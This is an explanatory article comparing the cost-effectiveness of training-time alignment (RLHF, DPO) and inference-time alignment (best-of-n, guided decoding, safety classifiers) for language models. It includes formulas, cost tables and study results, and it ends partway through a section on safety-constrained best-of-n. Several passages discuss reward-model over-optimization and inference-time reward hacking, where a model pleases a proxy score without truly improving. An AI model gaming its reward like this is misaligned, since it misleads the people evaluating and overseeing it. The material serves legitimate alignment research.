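# Cost-Effectiveness of Inference-Time versus Training-Time Alignment of Language Models

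## Alignment in the weights and alignment at run time

Aligning a language model means shaping its behaviour to fit goals and limits that people have set. Training-time alignment does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and improves behaviour while the model is answering. ("Inference" means running a finished model, and "run time" means the same.) Developers pay for training-time alignment once, before release, and for inference-time alignment every time a user sends a question. Commercial chat systems commonly combine the two, so in practice developers choose how much of each to use.

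### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

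π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

where π stands for the model. Because of the random draw, one prompt can yield many different answers, some better than others, and run-time methods exploit that spread. The network also has to run once for every token, so a longer answer costs more, and sixteen answers cost roughly sixteen times as much to write as one.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by naming George W. Bush and then rambling about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further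 training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

That further training begins with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers to reply as an assistant would. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the common starting point for both routes. From there a developer can keep changing the weights, or freeze them and adjust the answers at run time.

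What counts as better behaviour depends on who judges. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that acts in line with the user's intention, including both explicit instructions and unstated expectations such as telling the truth and causing no harm. The usual shorthand is "helpful, honest and harmless". They acknowledged that their procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own hired labelers and researchers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, adds that matching human preferences does not establish that a model is truthful or safe. Both cautions also apply to run-time methods that rely on the same labelers' judgments of what makes a good answer.

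### The training route

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to raise the score that a second model, the reward model, gives its answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

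A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, *r*. Developers fit it to pairs of answers, assuming that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have the same score, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one, and when the first scores one point higher, the judge prefers it about 73 percent of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable.

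The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a model under training can learn to please it in ways no person would endorse. Over-optimization is the name for pushing the score past the point where real quality stops improving. RLHF guards against it with a penalty on distance from the reference model. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how much that movement costs. With a large β the model stays close to where it began; with a small one the training has more freedom to chase reward.

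Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, at the same size, 85 percent of the time. That figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a simple run-time method that changes no weights closed part of the gap, though far from all of it. Labelers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent. This suggests that training can lower the cost of each later answer as well as improve it, because a far smaller model may be good enough. RLHF lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the training recovered much of the loss.

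Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shorter path to the same objective. The penalized objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In words, the ideal aligned model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. Solving for *r* turns the reward into β times the logarithm of π*/π_ref, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so drops out of any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to fit the language model straight to pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with the reference model as the baseline.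 The method still needs the pairs.

According to Lambert, several studies that held the training data fixed found that reinforcement learning gave slightly better quality than DPO. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style methods, and he thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

### The run-time route

Inference-time alignment is a looser category, and its methods fall into four families.

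**Selecting among answers.** In best-of-n, the system draws *n* answers to a prompt from the frozen model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. The team started with a GPT-3 model trained to answer questions by browsing the web in imitation of human demonstrations. Judges preferred the reinforcement-learning version to this imitation model 58 percent of the time, and preferred best-of-64 to it 68 percent of the time. The team suggested that web browsing may favor best-of-n, since repeated attempts reach different pages and the reward model can choose among them with hindsight. Best-of-64 also requires 64 browsing sessions per question, and the team found that reinforcement learning gave some benefit when inference compute was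 more limited.

Selection cannot return an answer better than the best one the frozen model produced, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) identifies as a basic limitation of all sampling methods.

**Guided decoding** intervenes during generation, adjusting the choice of each next token with a reward, a value estimate or a second model. ARGS, an early method, uses a reward signal. Controlled Decoding trains a scorer to judge unfinished text and uses its scores to bias the next-token probabilities. Consulting a separate reward model during generation is slow, and *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies these calls as the major cause of inefficiency in such methods. It proposes replacing the reward model with a small language model that already reflects human preferences. Other methods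 work on blocks of text rather than tokens. For instance, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) applies best-of-n to each block.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes by running a DPO-trained model alongside the reference model it came from. At each step, the method discards tokens to which the DPO model assigns low probability, then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. Running two models takes about as much compute as drawing two answers, so best-of-2 is the natural baseline. Across six preference datasets and four models, the method beat best-of-2 in 59 to 95 percent of comparisons, with the smallest margins on HH-RLHF, a dataset built around helpful and harmless dialogue. The method needs a DPO model to begin with, so a developer pays for both DPO training and the extra computation at run time.

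A safety classifier is either a model, often much smaller than the one it guards, or a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. It screens the prompt, the answer or both, and can block them. Lowering the blocking threshold stops more harmful text but also increases over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. The classifier needs training, but this doesn't change the guarded model's weights.

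Written instructions are simpler still. Before the conversation starts, the developer inserts a system prompt, which the user usually does not see. Lambert describes system prompts as a way to supply context, such as the date, or to patch behaviour. The model has to process this text along with every conversation. It follows the prompt because earlier fine-tuning taught it to follow instructions, whereas a base model might continue the text instead.

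**Longer reasoning.** Many recent models write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text for their own use, before answering, and writing more of them takes more inference compute. Türkoğlu gives an early example from a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o averaged 711 output tokens and solved 24.7 percent. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about twelve times as much text per problem, but the two models differ in much more than length, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens. Longer reasoning uses compute at run time, although reinforcement learning during training instilled much of the habit. These mathematics results also leave open whether the extra text improves conduct.

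### Fixed cost and per-query cost

If a method costs *F* to set up and adds *c* to each query, then after *q* queries the developer has spent *F* + *c* · *q*. Training has a large *F* and a small *c*, and its average cost per query falls as use grows. Run-time methods usually have a smaller *F*, but the developer keeps paying *c* on every query.

*HyperAlign* (2026) does this calculation for image generators. The method trains a small auxiliary network for 8 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to replace an optimization that rival methods repeat for each picture. For 1,000 prompts, HyperAlign took 8.83 hours including training, while two rivals with no training stage took 66 and 83 hours. The rivals took four or five minutes per picture, and HyperAlign took about three seconds. According to the paper, the comparison is not entirely equivalent. The size of the gap also does not carry over to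 language models, where drawing four answers instead of one multiplies the compute used for generation by four, not eighty.

The formula simplifies both terms. Training can raise *c*, because RLHF tends to make answers longer and every token costs money. *F* includes the cost of developing the post-training recipe as well as the final run, and Lambert estimates that development can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

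Run-time methods also have set-up costs. Best-of-n, for example, needs a reward model trained on preference data, so a developer who chooses it over RLHF still goes through the first two steps of the InstructGPT recipe and skips only the third, reinforcement learning. That step uses no human labels, so the developer still pays contractors for demonstrations and rankings. Compared with DPO, even this saving mostly disappears, because each method requires one training run on the same preference pairs, best-of-n to train the reward model and DPO to train the aligned model itself. Some teams avoid the expense by using a ready-made reward model, but they then accept someone else's preferences.

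A developer choosing between the two routes first needs to know how much each improves answers, starting from the same reference model and using the same judge. The next step is to find how many samples best-of-n needs to match the trained model, which determines the extra cost per query and therefore the volume at which training becomes cheaper. Latency needs separate consideration, because drawing answers in parallel multiplies the cost but not the wait, although the user still sees nothing until selection is finished. The developer then needs to consider conditions under which an average win rate is a poor guide. Some users will deliberately try to elicit harmful answers, and if the developer releases the weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to run the selection step or the classifier. The developer also needs to know how soon a changed instruction, a new classifier or a retrained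 model could correct a fault found after launch.

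## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test varies only whether the developer uses compute to change the model's weights or to align each answer at inference time. Both approaches have to use the same reference model, preference data, reward model, test prompts, judge and cost accounting.

### What to hold equal

Training-time and inference-time alignment should start from the same reference model. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on fresh demonstrations, runs DPO on it, and compares the result with best-of-n on the older checkpoint. Some of the gain the team credits to DPO would come from the demonstrations.

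Matching the preference signal is easy for RLHF, because one reward model can both guide training and pick among samples, as in the WebGPT comparison. DPO has no reward model, so the evaluator should train the selection model on the same pairs that DPO sees. A downloaded reward model trained on ten times the data would give best-of-n an advantage unrelated to selection. The amount of data matters a good deal, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size they tried barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

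The reward model used for optimization cannot also grade the results, because best-of-n picks the answers that model scores highest and is almost guaranteed to win. To avoid paying human judges, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of them. They then optimized against a proxy with reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and graded the results with the gold model. The weakness of this design is that it uses a model in place of human judges throughout.

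Neither route should use the test prompts for training, and the prompts should resemble the traffic the developer expects, because the kind of task affects how much run-time compute helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Several attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent software environment. Sample size also matters, because a win rate of 60 percent measured on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

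### The cost ledger

The table lists what a developer pays for under each method. "Once" means before launch.

| Cost | RLHF | DPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | once | once | once |
| Training the reward model | once | none | once |
| Training rollouts and their scores | once | none | none |
| Updating the language model's weights | once | once | none |
| Repeated tuning runs | many | many | some, for the reward model and *n* |
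| Answers written per query | 1 | 1 | *n* |
| Reward-model calls per query | 0 | 0 | *n* |

A large part of the cost of RLHF is inference done before deployment, because the model has to write rollouts, the answers that the reward model scores. The share of training time spent on rollouts depends on their length. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed a 32-billion-parameter model on prompts and answer lengths taken from production traffic. Rollouts took 49 percent of each training step, and 58 percent when the researchers lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts the share above 68 percent, and *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84 percent for a code model and 91 percent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens.

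Scoring an answer takes less compute than generating it, because a reward model reads the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives typical timings for one training step of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. Generating 128 answers of 512 tokens takes 30 to 45 seconds, and scoring them takes 5 to 8, which adds about a sixth to the generation time. Best-of-n has a similar overhead on live traffic, which varies with the size of the reward model. Guided decoding can add far more.

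The tuning row is the easiest to leave out and can be the largest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) used to develop Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final DPO runs used 1,947 of the project's 67,269 DPO GPU-hours, and the final reinforcement learning runs used about 115,000 of 1.41 million. Total GPU-hours were therefore roughly 35 times those of the final runs for DPO and 12 times for reinforcement learning, both within the range Lambert suggests. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports the same pattern for the speech model Moshi, where phases that used negligible resources in the final run could use significant resources during research. The Olmo team's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can verify, such as passing a test, so an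 RLHF developer would also have to count the reward-model calls.

A developer who copies a published recipe avoids most of the tuning, so the comparison should report the total cost with and without tuning. The same applies to best-of-n, because its reward model also takes several tries to get right.

Some methods would also rank differently by electricity use than by GPU-hours. In the final reinforcement-learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the GPUs that generated rollouts and the GPUs that updated the weights logged 2,853 hours each. The rollout GPUs used nearly five times as much energy because the others were idle much of the time.

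### Curves of gain against compute

The quality of best-of-n depends on *n*. At *n* = 1 it is the reference model, which any competent training run beats, but at a large enough *n* it may overtake the trained model. An evaluator who reports only one value of *n* therefore decides which method wins by choosing that value, perhaps without noticing.

Testing models at a single token budget can hide how much they would improve with a larger one. McFadyen and colleagues tested frontier models on mathematics, expert knowledge, medicine and software engineering, with token budgets well above the usual ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. They recommend reporting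 performance as a function of inference compute, over a shared range and at matched budgets. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) adds that the curves of different models cross, so a ranking at one budget reverses at another. Both studies measured capability rather than comparing alignment methods, but comparing alignment methods at a single budget can mislead in the same way.

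For alignment, the evaluator can plot win rate against compute per query, with one curve for best-of-n on the reference model and another for best-of-n on the trained model. The trained model's single-answer result is the left end of its curve. RLHF also has an adjustable training setting, the penalty β, and training at several values of β shows whether the trained model's result is a good one or just the one where the team stopped.

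### Win rate and KL divergence

A system's win rate against the reference model is the chance that a judge prefers its answer to the reference model's answer to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Ties usually count as half a win, so two identical systems score 0.5. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prefer win rate to average reward because reward scores have no fixed scale, while a win rate depends only on their order.

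Written out for one prompt, KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], over answers *y* drawn from π

with natural logarithms, hence the unit, nats. The evaluator then averages over prompts. At 3 nats, a typical answer from the new system is about twenty times as likely under that system as under the reference model. For a trained model the evaluator can estimate KL by sampling answers and running both networks over them to get the two probabilities.

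Developers want a low KL because a model that has changed little has probably kept its other abilities. KL is a rough guide, though, as Gui and colleagues found large changes in answer length that the measured KL did not reflect.

### The formulas for best-of-n

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives both numbers if the reward model is also the judge and no two answers get the same score.

Replace each answer's score by its rank *u*, the fraction of the reference model's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer drawn at random from the reference model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

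density at *u* = n · uⁿ⁻¹

An answer of rank *u* beats one random reference answer with probability *u*, by the definition of rank. Averaging over the winner's rank,

win rate = ∫₀¹ u · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a quicker argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose we draw *n* + 1 answers from the reference model, give *n* to best-of-n and compare its choice with the remaining one. The top answer is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so best-of-n selects it with probability n/(n + 1).

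For the KL, the density also tells how much selection has changed the odds. Best-of-n returns an answer of rank *u* with n · uⁿ⁻¹ times the probability it has under the reference model. KL is the average logarithm of that multiplier:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

Under the winner's density, integration by parts gives −1/n for the average of log *u*. Therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

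The minus sign is easy to check. The multiplier never exceeds *n*, so its average logarithm cannot exceed log *n*.

| *n* | Win rate against one reference answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

The win rate against the reference model soon approaches 100 percent. Going from 16 samples to 64 adds four points, yet by the same argument best-of-64 beats best-of-16 in 64 of every 80 contests, or 80 percent. Two strong systems should therefore be compared directly with each other as well as with the reference.

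The KL grows slowly. Once *n* is large the second term is close to 1, so KL ≈ log n − 1 and

n ≈ e^(KL + 1)

Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Matching a trained model with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference takes about e⁶, or 400, samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises keeping KL between 3 and 10 during RLHF, which corresponds to about 54 to 60,000 samples. Few developers would pay for the upper half of that range on live traffic.

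### Where the formulas fail

Beirami and colleagues showed that both formulas are upper bounds. They are nearly exact when the reference model has many possible answers, each improbable. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error in the KL at *n* = 64 is below 0.01 nats by their bound.

The formula can overestimate the KL of best-of-n on short factual questions, where a model may have only a few distinct answers. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the reward model scores one higher, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time. Its KL therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Its win rate never exceeds 0.75, because half of the reference model's answers are the same good answer, and each tie counts as half a win. Beirami and colleagues saw the formula overshoot at around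 20 samples on real prompts such as a question about the capital of France. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that coarse rewards, such as the share of test cases passed, also produce ties, which make the no-ties solution an approximation. Published curves that plot best-of-n with the formula can therefore understate its performance, since its true KL is equal or lower.

The gap between the reward model's scores and anyone else's judgments is larger. The formula gives best-of-64 a win rate of 98 percent as scored by the reward model, but human judges in the WebGPT experiment preferred it 68 percent of the time. The reward model had learned only part of what people liked, so best-of-n is also open to over-optimization.

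The conversion from KL to samples also assumes that a trained model improves as much per nat as best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, whereas training takes many steps, each starting from the previous one, and some of that movement has nothing to do with reward. They conclude that KL is the wrong measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. A model at 5 nats may be only as good as best-of-30, and finding out requires measuring its win rate.

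### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for its KL

Gui and colleagues derived the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(c·u), where *u* is the answer's rank and the constant *c* sets how far the policy moves from the reference model. This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with ranks in place of raw scores. Best-of-n multiplies by n · uⁿ⁻¹ instead, and its win rate is very close to the best possible. The gap is largest at *n* = 2 and shrinks as *n* grows. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and wins 66.7 percent of the time, while the best possible policy at that KL wins 67.6 percent.

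If the reward model that selects the best-of-n samples also judges the comparison, no model 5 nats from the reference can have a win rate much above that of best-of-400. Best-of-n therefore needs at most about 400 samples to match such a model, and fewer if some of the model's KL comes from changes that don't raise its win rate.

The theorem relies on the same assumption of many improbable answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a toy case with three possible answers in which best-of-n falls clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and KL until *n* reaches about 50. It proposes picking among the samples at random, favoring those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies another variant, which draws a random number of samples and comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum.

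More important for a cost comparison, the theorem weighs win rate against KL, whereas a developer pays for compute. Gui and colleagues themselves say that comparing best-of-n with a trained model on these terms is "not fully fair", because best-of-n draws *n* answers per query. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that keeps drawing until an answer passes a fixed score. If one answer in four passes, it draws four on average and wins 87.5 percent of the time, against 80 percent for best-of-4. Its KL is 1.39 nats, more than double that of best-of-4. Best-of-n therefore looks better than this method when win rate is plotted against KL, but worse when it is plotted against the average number of samples.

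### How comparisons mislead

The simplest fault is a weak training-time baseline. Gao and colleagues left most settings of their reinforcement-learning algorithm at the defaults and warn that other settings might show different trends, so part of the inefficiency they measured may come from a lack of tuning. If an evaluator spends weeks choosing a reward model for best-of-n and one afternoon on DPO, the result reflects the difference in tuning effort. A reasonable remedy is to give both methods equal tuning budgets and count the tuning toward each method's total cost.

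Generous scoring can similarly inflate the results of the run-time route. McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any of its submitted answers was right. In runs where the model got no feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when they scored only the first or last submission. An alignment test should credit best-of-n only for the answer the reward model selects, not for a better one among the rejected samples.

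Language models now do much of the judging, and many of them favour long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, when human raters called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. Because RLHF tends to lengthen answers, a judge with this bias can overstate the gain from training by rewarding the extra length. Selection has the same problem, because a reward model with the same bias will favour the longest of its *n* samples.

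One check for length bias is to recompute the win rate on answers of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this when comparing two reward models, keeping only pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The preferred model still won 52 to 58 percent of the time, but only 100 to 250 pairs were left, so the margin of error is six to ten points. Dubois and colleagues instead keep every pair and use regression to remove the effect of length, as described in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

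Evaluators can also control for other judge biases. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges rate answers from their own model families more highly, so the judge should not share a family with either the reference model or the reward model.

A single win rate for "helpful and harmless" answers hides any tradeoff between the two aims. Gui and colleagues report one on a dialogue dataset that mixes them, which is suitable for testing their theorem but not for deciding what to deploy. On a test with 900 ordinary requests and 100 harmful ones, a system that wins 65 percent of the ordinary contests and only 20 percent of the harmful ones still has an overall win rate above 60 percent. A judge looking for helpfulness may also mark down a correct refusal. *PRIMEAPE*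 scores safety, truthfulness and relevance separately. A comparison of alignment methods should do the same, put harmful requests in their own test set, and separately count the harmless requests that each system refused.

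## How many samples it takes to match a trained model

The matching number is the smallest *n* at which best-of-n on the reference model does as well as the trained model, according to the same judge on the same prompts. Most experiments test a single value of *n*, so they show only whether the matching number is above or below it.

### The early comparisons

In the 2021 WebGPT experiment, reinforcement learning won 58 percent of comparisons with the imitation model, and best-of-64 won 68 percent. The logistic formula for preferences gives a rough estimate of how the two would have compared directly. The odds of beating the imitation model were 0.68/0.32, or 2.1, for best-of-64 and 0.58/0.42, or 1.4, for reinforcement learning. The ratio is about 1.5, which means best-of-64 would have won roughly 61 percent of direct comparisons. By this estimate, fewer than 64 samples would have matched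 the trained model.

By 2023, best-of-n was a standard baseline for new training methods. AlpacaFarm, a test-bed for methods that learn from human feedback, compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm then common in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues also used it as a baseline in the DPO paper that year. They considered it strong but impractical, since the model must generate *n* answers to every query.

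### Sixty-four samples against a DPO model

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, compared a method related to best-of-n with a DPO model. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only instruction fine-tuning. To choose among the answers, they used a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two answers together and estimates how often people would prefer the first.

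They chose pairwise comparison because a single score cannot represent circular preferences. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to outscore B, B outscore C, and C outscore A.

The method treats selection as a game in which two players each pick one of the 64 answers and the player whose answer is preferred wins. It computes a Nash equilibrium, a probability distribution over the answers that no other choice beats more than half the time according to the preference model, and draws an answer from it. With the three raters above, each answer has a probability of one third. When one answer beats every other, it is always chosen. Hosseini and colleagues shorten the method's name, Best-of-Nash,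 to BoN, which usually stands for best-of-n, so their tables are easy to misread.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise the pair was a draw, worth half a win. A score of 50 percent therefore means that a system did as well as the reference answers, so these figures are not comparable with WebGPT's, which measure improvement over the starting model.

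On 100 summarization prompts, the expected win rate rose from 62.9 percent with one sample to 73.5 percent with 64, close to that of a DPO version of the same model. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as matching DPO in one place and approaching it in another. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is up to nine points either way, so the experiment is too small to show which description is right.

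The choice of task may also have helped the run-time method. The DPO model had been trained on two other datasets in the study, HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following), and the team left it out of the comparisons on both because they considered including it unfair. But a developer would normally train on preference pairs from the intended task, so the omitted comparisons are closer to the choice a developer faces. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 44.1 to 68.8 percent on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9 to 48.8 percent on UltraFeedback, with no trained model for comparison.

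The number of samples also understates the cost. Best-of-Nash compares every pair of answers, which takes

n(n − 1)/2 comparisons

or 2,016 at *n* = 64 and 8,128 at *n* = 128. Each comparison covers two answers, so the preference model reads 4,032 answers in order to choose among 64. In the handbook timings quoted earlier, scoring an answer took about a sixth as long as writing it. At that ratio, the comparisons would take roughly ten times as long as generating the 64 answers. Summarization would cost more still, because the preference model also has to read the text being summarized. A much smaller preference model would reduce the bill. Hosseini and colleagues found that one with 0.4 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size, gave similar win rates on summarization, which would bring the comparisons down to about half the generation time.

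They also prove a guarantee, but it gives no practical guide to *n*. It requires at least

4 · log(2/ε) · C samples

where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is at least one divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest answer. If the rarest answer had a probability of one in a million and ε were 0.1, the theorem would ask for about 12 million samples. Its limit on how far the result can fall short of the true equilibrium is 3 · ε · C, which in this case is 300,000 on a scale that ends at 1. The evidence for 64 samples is therefore entirely experimental.

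### What ordinary best-of-n achieves

Another experiment from the same study helps separate the value of the equilibrium from the value of drawing many answers. Hosseini and colleagues kept all the pairwise comparisons but skipped the equilibrium, returning the answer with the highest average preference over the others. This scored 72.5 percent on summarization, 67.9 on HelpSteer2 and 45.7 on UltraFeedback, between one and three points below Best-of-Nash. The scores were close because circular preferences were uncommon. In 73.8 percent of the sets of 64 answers, one answer beat all the others, and the equilibrium then consists of that answer alone.

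The second experiment used ordinary best-of-n. The team trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, starting both from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and drew 128 answers per prompt from the 8B reference model. Against the human-preferred answer, a random answer won 47 percent of the time, the reward model's choice won 64 percent, and the Best-of-Nash choice won 68 percent. Ordinary selection achieved 17 of the 21 points of improvement with 128 scorings per query instead of 8,128 comparisons, so a developer who can draw 128 samples would probably choose it.

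The study also compares Best-of-Nash with Nash-MD, which fine-tunes the weights toward the same kind of equilibrium using the same preference model. On HelpSteer2, with a 0.6-billion-parameter reference model, the expected win rate was 34.2 percent before alignment and 50.5 percent for Best-of-Nash with 64 samples. For Nash-MD, the results table gives 41.5 percent, which matches the wins and draws it lists, but the text gives 40.5. Nash-MD mostly turned losses into draws. Its outright wins rose only from 13 to 14 percent, compared with 29 percent for Best-of-Nash.

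Sixty-four samples beat the trained model here by about nine points, so fewer would have been enough to match it. However, the training run made only one pass over the data, with a single reported set of settings, and a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap. Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model size and training budget. The preference model had 8 billion parameters, thirteen times as many as the model that generated the answers, so most of the compute per query went into judging answers.

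### Twenty samples with a limit on harm

Selecting for helpfulness alone can make a system less safe, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may be the most harmful one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a way for best-of-n to balance helpfulness and safety, and compares it with training methods that do the same.

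They trained two scoring models on BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The reward model gives an answer a helpfulness score *r*, and the cost model gives it a harm score *c*. Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest value of

r − λ · c

where λ is the price, in points of helpfulness, of one point of harm. At λ = 0.6, an answer that scores 2 points higher on helpfulness but 4 points higher on harm loses to its safer rival, because 2 − 0.6 · 4 is negative.

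The developer sets a limit on average harm, and a binary search finds the λ that meets it, since raising λ never increases expected harm. Chittepu and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. Because later prompts might differ from these, they repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and chose a value near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen λ was 0.6.

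They drew *n* = 20 answers per prompt at test time. They advise against using fewer answers than in calibration, since a smaller *n* means less exploration and the calibrated λ would then penalize harm too heavily. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the token probabilities and so gives a more varied set of answers to select from.

The team compared best-of-20 with models trained by two methods, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to raise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. SafeDPO has the same goal but uses a DPO-style objective on modified preference pairs. SafeDPO had no public code, so the team reimplemented it with the published settings. Each system answered 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails.

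One judge was a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that score helpfulness and harm separately. By its scores, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe-RLHF had the best overall trade-off. Best-of-20 gave highly harmful answers with λ set to zero, and setting λ to 2 made it less helpful with little gain in safety.

GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, rated each answer from 1 to 10 on both qualities. It also placed Safe-RLHF first and rated the trained models above the run-time methods overall, with best-of-20 comparable to SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed when λ, the penalty on harm, was set to 0, 0.6 or 2.

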